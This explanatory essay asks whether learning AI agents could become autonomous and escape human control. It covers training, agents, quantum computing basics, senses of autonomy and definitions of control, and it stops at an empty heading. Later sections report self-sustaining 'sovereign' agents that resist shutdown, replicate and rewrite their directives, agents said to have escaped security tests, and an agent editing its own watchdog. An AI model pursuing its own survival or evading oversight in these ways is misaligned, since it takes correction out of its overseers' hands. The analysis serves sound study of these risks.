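# Could advanced AI, including AI on quantum computers, become autonomous and escape human control?

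## Systems that learn and act, and what a quantum computer is

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. People disagree about whether systems that learn and act for themselves could cause it. A related question is whether quantum computers, which calculate by the rules of quantum physics, would make it more likely.

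"Becoming autonomous" can mean several things. A system may work for hours without help and still do exactly what its operators asked. It may become more capable while its goals stay the same. It may also pursue a goal its developers never intended, which both weak and strong systems can do. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A faster computer, for instance, bears directly on capability, but showing that it affects goals or human oversight takes a separate argument. All of these arguments depend on how developers make such systems, what the systems do when they run, and what in them can change afterwards.

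### How a system learns

A self-learning system acquires through training or experience the behaviour that a programmer would otherwise have written out. Nearly all such systems today are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. The network uses these weights to turn numbers that represent an image or a text into other numbers, such as a score for each possible answer, and its output is useless if the weights are random.

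Training needs a measure of how wrong the output is, and this measure is the training objective. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), who compare the weights to knobs, describe the procedure for a network that sorts images into categories. The training program shows the network an image, takes the score for each category, and computes the distance between these scores and the desired ones. It then works out, for every weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight went up by a tiny amount, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

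new weight = old weight − η × (change in error per unit of change in the weight)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If raising a weight by 0.001 would raise the error by 0.002, the slope is 2, and with η at 0.01 the program lowers that weight by 0.02. A large network has at least hundreds of millions of weights, and training repeats the correction many times. Developers choose the data, the layout of the network and the objective, but they do not choose the individual weights or write the rules that the finished network follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the inner workings of current models as still poorly understood.

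The simplest training data is a set of examples with known answers. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots and most AI agents, start with this kind of data. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on an immense collection of text to predict the next piece of each text, and the right answer is the piece that actually comes next. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the model in post-training, partly with further examples of good answers.

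Reinforcement learning does without the model answer. The system tries something, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the weights so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out the arithmetic for a language model. The model wrote sixteen answers to each question in mathematics, programming or logic. A program checked whether the final answer was correct and in the required format, and ignored the reasoning that had led to it. Training then compared each answer's reward with those of the other fifteen:

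advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose that four of the sixteen answers are right and that, ignoring format, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the word choices in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, there is no difference to learn from. The version of the model that had only this kind of training after pre-training improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Through trial and error, it also came to write longer solutions and check its own steps. The developers had chosen what to reward but had not explicitly taught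 it to do either.

Self-play goes a step further: the program also produces its own practice material. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave a program called AlphaZero the rules of chess, a network with random weights, and no human games. For any position the network produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. AlphaZero played both sides. Before each move it used the network to search through possible continuations, and the search yielded a better set of move probabilities, π. The rules of chess settled the result z at the end of the game: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then lowered this quantity:

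(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows when the network predicts the result wrongly, and the second falls as the network's move probabilities get closer to those from the search. The last term, in which θ stands for all the weights and c for a constant, keeps the weights from growing too large. The updated network played the next games against itself, so the opponent improved along with the player. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was ahead of Stockfish, a champion chess program that judged positions using methods human experts had refined by hand. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) contrast this approach with their earlier programs for the board game Go, which had started from thousands of games between people.

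Games suit this method unusually well because their rules clearly determine the result of each game. The skill learned is also narrow. AlphaZero's learning procedure worked for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

Researchers have since applied self-play to language models, where there are no game rules to determine a winner. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes tasks, solves them and learns from both. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has one model alternate between a Challenger, which writes instructions, and a Solver, which carries them out. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, start from two networks with random weights. A generator writes small computer programs, and a learner has to predict their output. They first considered rewarding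 the generator for output that was hard to predict, but a program can produce such output by mixing in random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. After comparing several candidates at small scale, they chose a reward for programs that extend what the learner has recently learned. With more computing power, the learner became steadily better at predicting real text, images and music, none of which it had trained on. This is a proof of concept, some way from a finished language model. Although the system learned without human examples, people still decided what would count as progress.

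### How an agent acts

A language model by itself turns an input into an output and stops. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, usually called scaffolding, that gives it access to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a command line. An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal and observes the results as it goes. The software developer Simon Willison defines this kind of agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

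For example, a user might ask an agent to fix a program that crashes on large files. The scaffolding sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model writes a short plan and then, in a fixed format, a request to open a certain file. The scaffolding opens the file and adds its contents to the model's input. The model uses this longer input to produce its next request, perhaps to change a line, and then another to run a test. If the test fails, the scaffolding adds the error message to the input, and the model tries a different change. The loop ends when the test passes, when the agent asks the user for a decision, or when it reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

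In *Building effective agents*, the AI company Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand and the model only fills them in. Agents are for tasks where nobody can predict how many steps there will be. Early errors are more likely to compound in agents, and Anthropic recommends extensive testing in closed-off environments. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, draws a similar distinction in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026). Ordinary software executes predefined instructions, whereas an agent interprets its inputs and selects its own actions, so the institute argues that an organisation using one has to trust its judgement as well as its execution. The agent in the example was autonomous in how it pursued the goal, though the user still set that goal.

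### What stays fixed after training, and what can change

The weights of most current AI systems do not change while people use them, although the phrase "self-learning" suggests that they do. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, call language models fundamentally static because a model does not adjust its own weights when it encounters something new. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, give two practical reasons for this: retraining a large model after every session would cost far too much, and training it on a handful of recent interactions tends to damage its general abilities.

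Everything around the weights can change quickly. Chen and colleagues call this the harness. It consists of the standing instructions, the stored memories, files that describe useful skills, and the code that runs the loop. An agent can add a note after one task and retrieve it in the next, or rewrite its own instructions. To test how well agents learn this way, they froze one model's weights, gave the model streams of tasks whose subject or required procedure changed along the way, and compared three methods of updating the harness. By the end of the streams, success rates had risen by an average of 1.4 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the method.

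The gains were modest partly because new learning interfered with earlier learning. One method, which rewrites a section of instructions shared by every task, raised accuracy on questions about a motor-racing database from 52.5 to 60 per cent. After the agent had moved on to two other databases, accuracy on the racing questions fell to 50.5 per cent, lower than before any learning. Methods that store separate memories and look up the most similar one caused less forgetting, but sometimes retrieved a memory that did not fit the task.

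A model's weights do change when someone trains it further. Developers do this after release to keep a model up to date, and they can use agents' own experience as training data. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes agents learning either through prompts and memory, with frozen weights, or through further training. *ENGRAM* (2026) combines the two methods. It trains stored experience into the weights, and before removing the corresponding notes, it compares the updated model without them to the old model with them. In 2025, Gao and colleagues described agents that manage the whole process without human intervention as an aspiration, not yet the norm.

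Two copies of a model with identical weights can therefore behave differently, because they have gathered different notes or rewritten their instructions differently. Testing the weights before release covers only part of what will determine an agent's behaviour.

### What a quantum computer is

A quantum computer is a kind of hardware, and nothing in its definition involves learning or goals. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1, while a quantum computer stores it in qubits. The state of a qubit consists of two numbers called amplitudes, α for the outcome 0 and β for the outcome 1. When neither is zero, the qubit is in a superposition of 0 and 1. Measuring a qubit, or reading it out, returns an ordinary bit, which is 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Measurement also changes the qubit, a rule that *Machine learning & artificial intelligence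 in the quantum domain* (Dunjko and Briegel, 2017) includes among the basics of quantum theory. After a result of 0, the qubit is in the state 0 and its earlier amplitudes are gone. A set of n qubits has one amplitude for every string of n bits, so 20 qubits have 1,048,576 amplitudes, but measuring all 20 returns only one string of 20 bits.

Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative (in general they are complex numbers), so they can cancel as well as add up. This is called interference, and a single qubit is enough to show it. A standard operation, the Hadamard gate, turns the state 0 into amplitudes of 1/√2 for 0 and 1/√2 for 1, and turns the state 1 into amplitudes of 1/√2 and −1/√2. Applying it once to a qubit in state 0 makes a measurement equally likely to give 0 or 1. If the gate is applied twice with no measurement in between, the contributions to the amplitude for 0 are ½ and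 ½, which add up to 1, while those for 1 are ½ and −½, which add up to 0. A measurement then always gives 0, whereas tossing a coin a second time would leave the result random. A quantum algorithm is a sequence of such operations, designed so that contributions to wrong answers cancel and contributions to the right answer reinforce one another before measurement.

One operation on a quantum computer can act on the amplitudes of all possible answers together, but a measurement returns only one answer. The computer therefore can't try every answer at once and simply read off the best, as popular accounts often claim it does. Suppose a lock has one correct code of 20 bits. A quantum computer can put 20 qubits into an equal superposition of all the codes and run a check that marks the correct one in an extra qubit. Measuring at that point returns one random code with its mark, and the chance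 that it is correct is one in 1,048,576. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* notes that anyone content with a random answer could have picked one without the machine. To do better, the algorithm has to increase the amplitude of the right answer before anyone knows which one it is, and the dramatic gains known so far exploit special mathematical structure in the problem.

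According to *The Physical and Contextual Limits of Quantum Speedup* (2026), a quantum computer usually outputs a property of the whole function, such as its period, rather than a table of separate results. The smallest case is a function f that takes one bit and returns one bit. An ordinary computer has to evaluate f twice to find out whether f(0) and f(1) are equal. A quantum computer can find out with one evaluation, but that run doesn't reveal either value.

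## What autonomy means for a machine that learns

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law", and Greek writers used it to describe cities that made their own laws. Engineers use it more loosely. They would call a robot lawnmower autonomous because it cuts the grass while its owner is out, even though the owner decided that the grass needed cutting. Arguments about AI escaping human control often draw conclusions about machines that make their own laws from evidence about machines like the lawnmower. The word has at least four senses, and a machine can be autonomous in three of them but not the fourth.

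### Four senses of the word

A system acts autonomously when it operates without a person directing each step. This autonomy comes in degrees, since a system may run undirected for a second or a month, in one narrow setting or many. A system can be autonomous in this sense regardless of how it acquired its behavior.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use the word differently in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook. For them, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of what it has perceived and learned. Their example is the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance of its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the way there, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Evolution built in the assumption that the ball is still there, and the beetle's own experience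 doesn't correct it. Russell and Norvig don't recommend starting from nothing, because an agent with no built-in knowledge would at first have to act at random. Their sense, which might be called autonomy from built-in knowledge, concerns where an agent's behaviour comes from, regardless of whether anyone is supervising it.

American law has combined these two senses in one definition. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) traces the first legal definition of AI introduced in Congress to a defence act of 2018. The definition's opening clause covers any artificial system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that can learn from experience. Either property is enough. An autopilot that follows only rules written by a programmer could qualify because it works without significant oversight,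 and a spam filter could qualify because it learns from examples, even if a clerk checked each of its decisions.

An agent has autonomy over means when it can choose its own actions and subgoals in pursuit of a goal that someone else has set. Suppose a company instructs an agent to cut the company's electricity bill. The agent could negotiate a cheaper tariff, move heavy work to the night, or turn off the heating in an office where people are working. Because the instruction doesn't specify a method, the company may object strongly to what the agent does, even though the agent is pursuing exactly the goal it received.

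The remaining sense of autonomy is the one philosophers apply to persons. Immanuel Kant described it as the will's capacity to be a law to itself. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Harry Frankfurt, 1971) gives a more psychological account, using the example of an addict who wants a drug but also wants the craving not to govern what he does. Frankfurt thought that persons differ from other creatures because they can form preferences about their own desires. For a machine, autonomy in choosing ends means adopting or revising final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake.

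A self-chosen goal of this kind differs from an unintended goal, which guides a system's behaviour although its developers never meant it to. A guard dog, for example, may learn from a careless trainer to chase cyclists, a goal the trainer did not intend and the dog did not choose. Evidence that a machine pursues something its developers did not want is therefore not enough to show that it governs itself.

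### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

Several researchers have proposed scales for ranking AI agents by autonomy. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role. If an agent is helping to prepare a market report, the user at level 1 is an operator, who plans the report and calls on the agent for single jobs such as drawing a chart. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, and both the user and the agent plan and write. At level 3 the user is a consultant, and the agent takes the lead but asks the user for expertise and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or when a step needs consent, such as paying for access to a database. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the log and press an emergency stop but otherwise takes no part.

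Feng and his co-authors treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. The same model can power an agent at level 1 or level 5, depending on the software around it. They suggest that an independent body could issue certificates stating the highest level at which a given agent may operate in a given setting. The scale describes the role that designers give users, which may not be the role users actually play. For example, someone who clicks "approve" on every request without reading it has the role of approver but monitors the agent less than an observer would.

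In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel think a single scale leaves out too much. They rate an agent separately for its autonomy, its efficacy (how far it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its generality (the range of tasks it can handle). A driverless taxi ranks high on autonomy and can do physical damage, but it can do only one job. A chatbot with no tools can discuss nearly anything but change very little by itself. Separate ratings help in judging danger, because an agent that needs no supervision poses little threat if it cannot affect anything outside a simulation.

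Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue for a limit on AI autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). Their scale measures how much the model determines what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, which tools to call, and whether to continue with another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and her colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as people give up more control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

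That episode is good evidence for keeping a person between a machine's conclusion and an irreversible act, but weaker evidence for drawing the line at writing code. A much simpler program with authority to launch missiles would be far more dangerous than a coding agent that writes and runs new code in a sealed environment with no network connection. Mitchell and her colleagues do mean code that goes beyond constraints set in advance, so the danger depends largely on how well those constraints hold.

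A system can rank high for autonomy on any of these scales without choosing its own goals. An agent that works for a month with a person only observing may spend the whole month on a task that person gave it on the first day.

### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

In 1960 the journal *Science* published an exchange about whether such a machine could nevertheless get out of hand. It opened with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. One of his main examples was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. Samuel had reported the year before that eight or ten hours of machine play were enough for the program to learn to outplay the person who wrote it.

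Wiener argued that, contrary to the common view, a machine can surprise the people who built it. A machine that learns develops its strategy from experience its makers have not had, so they may be unable to predict what it will do. They might come to understand its behaviour by studying it at human speed, but a fast machine could finish acting before then. He compared this to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can respond to what he sees. If people cannot intervene in time, the outcome depends on the purpose they gave the machine at the start, and Wiener thought that people are bad at stating their purposes. His gravest example was a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If its makers score the games by a formal rule of victory, the machine may pursue victory under that rule even if that means sacrificing everything they care about, including their country's survival.

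Samuel answered four months later, in an article with the same title plus the words *A Refutation*. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it appears to have are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer supplied. He conceded that a machine might modify these subsidiary intentions, modify the rules for deriving them, and even design a more capable machine. But it could do none of this until someone had told it how to proceed, and Samuel held that no amount of such elaboration would give it a will of its own. He argued that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

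Wiener's argument withstands this reply because it does not assume that the machine has a will. It assumes that the machine chooses its means, acts faster than people can follow, and has a purpose that differs somewhat from what people want. Clark's *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* makes the same point about recent worries over AI, which depend on competence directed at a goal but not on consciousness or a desire to dominate. Wiener established that a goal's human origin does not guarantee a result that people would accept. He did not show that any particular machine would be fast or capable enough to do serious harm.

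Samuel showed that a machine's goals have causes and that people set those causes in motion. For the programs of 1960, this nearly meant that programmers knew what the goals were, since they had written the rules. Nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. Samuel's claim that people put everything in is still true of such a network if "everything" includes whatever training extracted from billions of pages of text, but then people can put a goal in without knowing it.

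Samuel's dilemma about magic is weaker. Many philosophers hold that human decisions can be free even though they have physical causes, because freedom depends on the kind of cause. On that view, a machine could have a will without magic, and human will would not have to be an illusion. The machine would need the right internal organisation, and Samuel offered no argument that it could not have it.

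A version of his position is common today. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which disclaims any special expertise in AI, discusses agents that had broken into outside computer systems and sees little evidence that they acted of their own volition. It adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. That addition makes the position compatible with Wiener's, because the article denies that machines have a will but does not infer that they are safe.

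### Who answers for what a machine has learned

If a machine's makers cannot foresee what it will do, it is unclear whether they can be blamed for it. Andreas Matthias (2004) examines this problem in *The Responsibility Gap*. He starts from the ordinary condition that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened. This condition is usually easy to apply to a conventional machine. The manufacturer specifies what the machine does under given conditions and is responsible for defects, while an operator who departs from the manual is responsible for the consequences.

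This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning in use. Suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot that adjusts its route and speed from experience, and after a year it has learned to take one corner fast because nobody has ever been standing there. Then it injures a visitor. The manufacturer did not program that behaviour and could not have found it by testing the robot before the sale. The hospital followed the manual, and the robot cannot be blamed in any useful sense. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for its actions, and that society must either stop using such machines or accept that its traditional ways of assigning responsibility do not cover them.

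The argument depends on autonomy from built-in knowledge, and it shows why Russell and Norvig's sense of the word matters outside textbooks. Its weak point is the inference that someone who could not foresee a particular act is not responsible for it. The manufacturer and the hospital could foresee that the robot would do things they had not anticipated, and they chose to let it move among visitors anyway. Many legal systems already make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for injuries whether or not the keeper could have predicted the particular attack. Such a rule determines who pays and gives them a reason to be careful, but it does not show that anyone deserved blame, which was Matthias's concern. For control, the more important part of his argument may be its factual premise that the maker's knowledge of a learning machine goes out of date while the machine is in use.

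### Could a machine revise its final goals?

So far the machine's final goal has stayed where people put it. Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a rational machine would want to keep it there. He imagined an agent that values books. Suppose someone offers to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The agent evaluates the offer with the goal it has now, and by that standard a future self that burns books would be a disaster. In symbols, let U be the agent's present measure of value and V the proposed replacement. The agent compares

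expected U if it keeps U with expected U if it switches to V

and not with expected V if it switches to V. If keeping U would lead to 1,000 books and switching would lead to none, the agent refuses, however much its altered self would enjoy the bonfire.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the same argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and listed preserving one's final goals among the instrumental goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would share. He allowed exceptions. For example, an agent that valued books would have reason to start valuing stamps instead if a rich collector promised to save 2,000 books in return, but it would make the change to serve its old goal. On Omohundro's and Bostrom's account, a perfectly rational machine would have great autonomy in choosing how to pursue its goals but almost none in choosing the goals themselves.

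Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) objected to this picture in *Fully Autonomous AI*. He found it odd that researchers call an agent with a fixed goal fully autonomous, when philosophers reserve the word for agents that can decide their own goals. He also doubted an assumption behind the argument for fixed goals, that a goal can stay the same while the agent's understanding of the world changes. An agent has to understand its goal in terms of what it thinks the world contains. A general AI, one able to learn about any subject, would keep revising its understanding of the world, and Totschnig argued that it might well modify its final goal in the process.

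The physicist Max Tegmark illustrates this difficulty with an AI that programmers instruct to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. As it learns more, the AI concludes that there are no souls, so its goal no longer refers to anything. It could stop acting or adopt a related goal, such as making people kind or making them believe that they will be saved, but the original goal does not determine which. Comparing expected U under each option gives no answer, because U no longer has a clear value for any of them.

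This shows that an agent may in some cases be unable to keep a goal fixed, even if it would prefer to. Whether it then chooses a new goal, as a person would, is harder to settle. To choose, it needs some standard for preferring one replacement to another. If it has such a standard, a follower of Omohundro can argue that the standard is its real final goal and hasn't changed. If it has none, the change of goal is accidental and therefore not self-government, whether the cause is a software fault or a random quantum event.

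People face the same difficulty but still seem to revise their goals, usually one at a time, by keeping most of what they value and asking whether one part fits with the rest. Someone may give up an ambition after noticing what it does to a friendship. A machine with several conflicting goals, and no formula for trading them off, could perhaps revise one in light of the others. The argument for fixed goals works best for an agent with a single, precise measure of value that covers every situation, and it weakens the more a machine resembles a person with vague and competing goals.

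It also assumes a machine that can consider changing its goal. The chess program AlphaZero searches through chess moves and does not consider changing the rule that scores a win, so it neither protects nor revises its objective. Current language models have no single place in their weights where a developer could look up a final goal. Totschnig's and Omohundro's arguments both concern machines more reflective than these. It is an open question whether the systems now in use have final goals as definite as either argument requires.

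### Five machines compared

The differences between the four senses of autonomy are clearest in particular machines. The last row of the table represents an agent that someone has instructed to keep running.

| Machine | Acts without direction | Behaviour comes from experience | Chooses its means | Chooses its ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, for years | No | No | No |
| Self-play chess program | Yes, within a game | Almost entirely | Yes, among legal moves | No |
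| Coding agent left alone for hours | Yes, until it finishes or stops | Mostly from training, a little from notes | Yes, widely | No |
| Computer worm | Yes, without a time limit | No | No | No |
| Agent set to keep itself running | Yes, while it can pay for its computer | Mostly from training, a little from notes | Yes, widely | No, if a person set the aim |

An ordinary thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off. It can run for years without anyone's attention, so acting autonomously does not amount to much by itself. Some newer thermostats learn when a household gets up and adjust their schedule. They are somewhat more autonomous in another sense, because they rely less on built-in knowledge, but that is no reason to fear them more.

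The chess program started with only the rules, so it has more autonomy from built-in knowledge than anything else in the table. But it can only make moves on a board, so none of its actions could hurt anyone. Judging danger by the degree of learning alone would wrongly rank it as the most dangerous.

The coding agent has autonomy both in acting and in choosing means. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) noted in March 2026 that agents used to finish tasks quickly while people stayed meaningfully involved, but that long unattended runs were becoming common. During such a run, the agent may make hundreds of choices its user would have had opinions about, such as which files to change, which outside software to install, and whether to work around an access restriction or report it. The user sets the goal and sees the result, but the agent's choices in between can depart from the user's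 wishes without anyone noticing.

The worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network, is the most instructive of the five. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a famous one in November 1988. The American appeals court that upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991) described how it worked. The program got into computers through a few known weaknesses and by guessing passwords, then checked whether a copy was already there. Morris feared that administrators would stop the worm by making their computers falsely answer "yes", so he programmed it to copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He underestimated how often copies would make this check. Duplicates piled up, and machines at universities and military sites across the country slowed down or crashed. When Morris saw this, he and a friend sent out an anonymous message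 explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help.

Morris's worm had learned nothing, chose only among the alternatives in its code, and had no goal in any sense that Kant or Frankfurt would recognise. It followed its author's instructions exactly, yet he could not stop it. Loss of control therefore does not require much autonomy, except in acting. Learning and choosing its own means would let a machine respond when defenders close off a route. Morris's program had a fixed list of ways in, so administrators could end the outbreak by repairing those few weaknesses.

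### Agents whose aim is to keep running

An agent that tries to keep itself running seems at first to be the clearest case of a machine with its own goals. The Center for a New American Security published a report on this possibility in 2026, *Sovereign Agents*, by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. Among agents that operate outside human control, Hayum distinguishes persistent agents, which pursue a fixed task that could end, from sovereign agents, which pursue their own survival indefinitely. The Romanian news site Digi24 reports in *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie* that agents from several companies escaped from cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026 and attacked real organisations, and that Hayum classes them as persistent.

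The report describes seven capabilities, which Hermes (2026) lists in *Guilty On Two Counts*, a review that an AI agent wrote for a personal blog. An agent has minimal sovereignty if it can sustain the computer and model it runs on and evolve its own directives. The other five capabilities are acquiring resources, building up a population of copies across many computers, coordinating those copies, resisting shutdown, and self-improvement. Hayum and his co-authors write that "if sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon". This forecast leaves open whether any exist.

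According to Digi24, Hayum gives three ways an agent could come to pursue its own survival: someone may tell it to survive, someone may give it a task so long or difficult that it never ends, or the agent may conclude that continuing to exist is the best way to carry out its mission. None of these requires the agent to be autonomous in choosing its final goals. In the first case, survival can be a final goal, but a person chose it. In the other two, a person chose the task, and the agent pursues survival only because it can't do the work if it is switched off.

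The report's example is Conway, a platform that appeared in February 2026. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, explains that an agent built on Conway's template has a digital wallet, and a program checks the balance at regular intervals. The agent economises when the balance is low, and the loop that runs it stops when the balance reaches zero. The makers plainly chose the aim here, because they designed the agent to survive rather than to complete any task. Conway Research sums up the arrangement as "if it cannot pay, it stops existing", and advertises the result as an agent that improves and copies itself with "no human operator required".

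The balance check works much like a thermostat, changing what the program does when the balance falls below a set level. The language model chooses how to earn money, which is autonomy in choosing means. The claims about self-improvement and copying are the makers' own description. Digi24 reports Hayum's caveat that agents were still limited when Conway appeared, though they have advanced considerably since.

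Other people also have motives for building such agents. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions two: an agent might earn profits for its creators, or they might release it as an open-ended experiment, in the spirit of early Bitcoin. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* reports meetings with people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of self-sustaining agents as performance art or out of conviction. This is one person's account of private conversations, but it suggests that the first sovereign agent might be released on purpose rather than escape.

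Evolving directives is the capability closest to autonomy in choosing ends, but the phrase covers very different things. Hermes claims to have edited its job description by adding a recovery procedure to the watchdog program that supervises it. Nobody has checked the claim, but if it is true, Hermes changed how it does its job without changing the job itself. An agent could also rewrite its instructions repeatedly until they no longer contained its original task. Each edit might look like a better way to carry out the previous instructions, and no single edit would be a decision to adopt a new final goal. The agent could end up pursuing a goal that neither it nor any person had chosen.

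According to Digi24, Hayum also recommends that people who release sovereign agents be liable for the harm those agents cause. This would narrow the gap Matthias described, because it ties responsibility to the decision to release the agent, which a person controlled, rather than to the agent's later conduct, which nobody could foresee. It works only if someone can find that person. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that an agent that buys its own computing power may keep running after its operator has lost interest or disappeared. The agent would still have the aim a human gave it, but nobody would be in a position to change that aim.

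## What control is, and when autonomy becomes a loss of it

An agent that keeps running after its owner has disappeared is out of control in an obvious sense, because nobody is left to change its aim. But if it only sells weather forecasts to pay for its server, hardly anyone has lost anything they cared about. Whether this is a loss of control depends on what control is, which much of the literature on the danger never defines. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition that starts from people's goals. Most other definitions concern control over the AI itself, and they disagree about ordinary cases.

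### Setting goals and reaching them

According to Chin and colleagues, people are in control if they can set goals they could plausibly attain and then reliably attain them. A lottery winner wasn't in control of becoming rich, because the win was luck. Someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will get what they want, but they don't control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. "Plausibly" and "reliably" have no fixed threshold, because a standard that suits computer equipment, such as working 95 per cent of the time, doesn't help in judging whether an artist makes good art.

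On this view, a town controls its drinking water if it can choose how clean the water should be and get that result, even if nobody at the waterworks understands the software. Control also depends on whose goals are considered, and which ones. When the *Titanic* sank, the captain lost his ship and his life, while some passengers still achieved their goal of reaching America, though late and without their luggage.

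Suppose the town uses an AI system to decide how much chlorine to add. To have control, the council must be able to set a target and change it when medical advice changes. The council loses this ability if it is deadlocked, or if it can vote for a new target but can't get the machinery to follow it. Chin and colleagues describe how AI could cause this loss. The system may have cost so much that its owners are reluctant to replace it, or it may run far away, or on a blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers maintain jointly), where nobody can turn it off.

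The waterworks also needs a working control loop. The loop measures the water, calculates a dose, adds the chlorine and measures again, and it can fail at any step. A sensor may drift, a valve may stick, or the chlorine may arrive after the contaminated water has left the reservoir. Detecting a problem doesn't help if the system misinterprets it. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her in Tempe, Arizona, but its software didn't correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path.

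The parts of the system, whether people or machines, need goals that fit with the town's. If the town pays a contractor for every clean sample, he may take all his samples from the cleanest tap. A machine can depart from its owner's goals too. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that contradicted the airline's policy. Goals only have to agree where they affect the work, so a delivery company need not care whether its driver wants to learn the guitar. But a rule that enforces agreement often also prevents a subordinate from doing something useful in an emergency.

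### Requisite variety

The remaining requirement is capacity. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the early figures in cybernetics, gave it the name "requisite variety" in 1956. Whoever wants to keep something steady needs enough different responses to match the different things that may disturb it. Ashby's law has a simple arithmetical form. Suppose that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then

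number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

If the waterworks faces twelve kinds of fault and has three responses, each response can produce a given outcome for only one fault. At most three faults can therefore end in the same outcome, so the twelve faults must lead to at least four different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, at least nine faults end badly, whichever responses the operators choose.

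Control depends on speed and capacity as well as the range of responses. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year, which is useless however powerful the heater is. An office that easily answers one request for information may fail when a thousand arrive at once. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. If the owner of a powerful heater caps its output to save fuel, the house still freezes in a blizzard. An emergency stop likewise fails if nobody is willing to press it.

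AI can upset this balance without disobeying anyone. People have used it to produce low-quality academic papers faster than moderators and reviewers can deal with them. Courts face a similar problem with fake evidence, which is easy to generate and hard to check. Chin and colleagues consider a journal overwhelmed in this way to have lost some control, although no AI has gained any.

Their broad definition is useful because it covers harm that people suffer even when every machine does what its user asked. But it also covers comatose patients and companies whose lorry drivers steal parcels, and it counts nearly every harm from AI as someone's loss of control. Chin and colleagues accept this and write that such losses have existed for a long time. A regulator who wants to know whether people can still stop a particular machine needs a narrower definition.

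### Control over the AI itself

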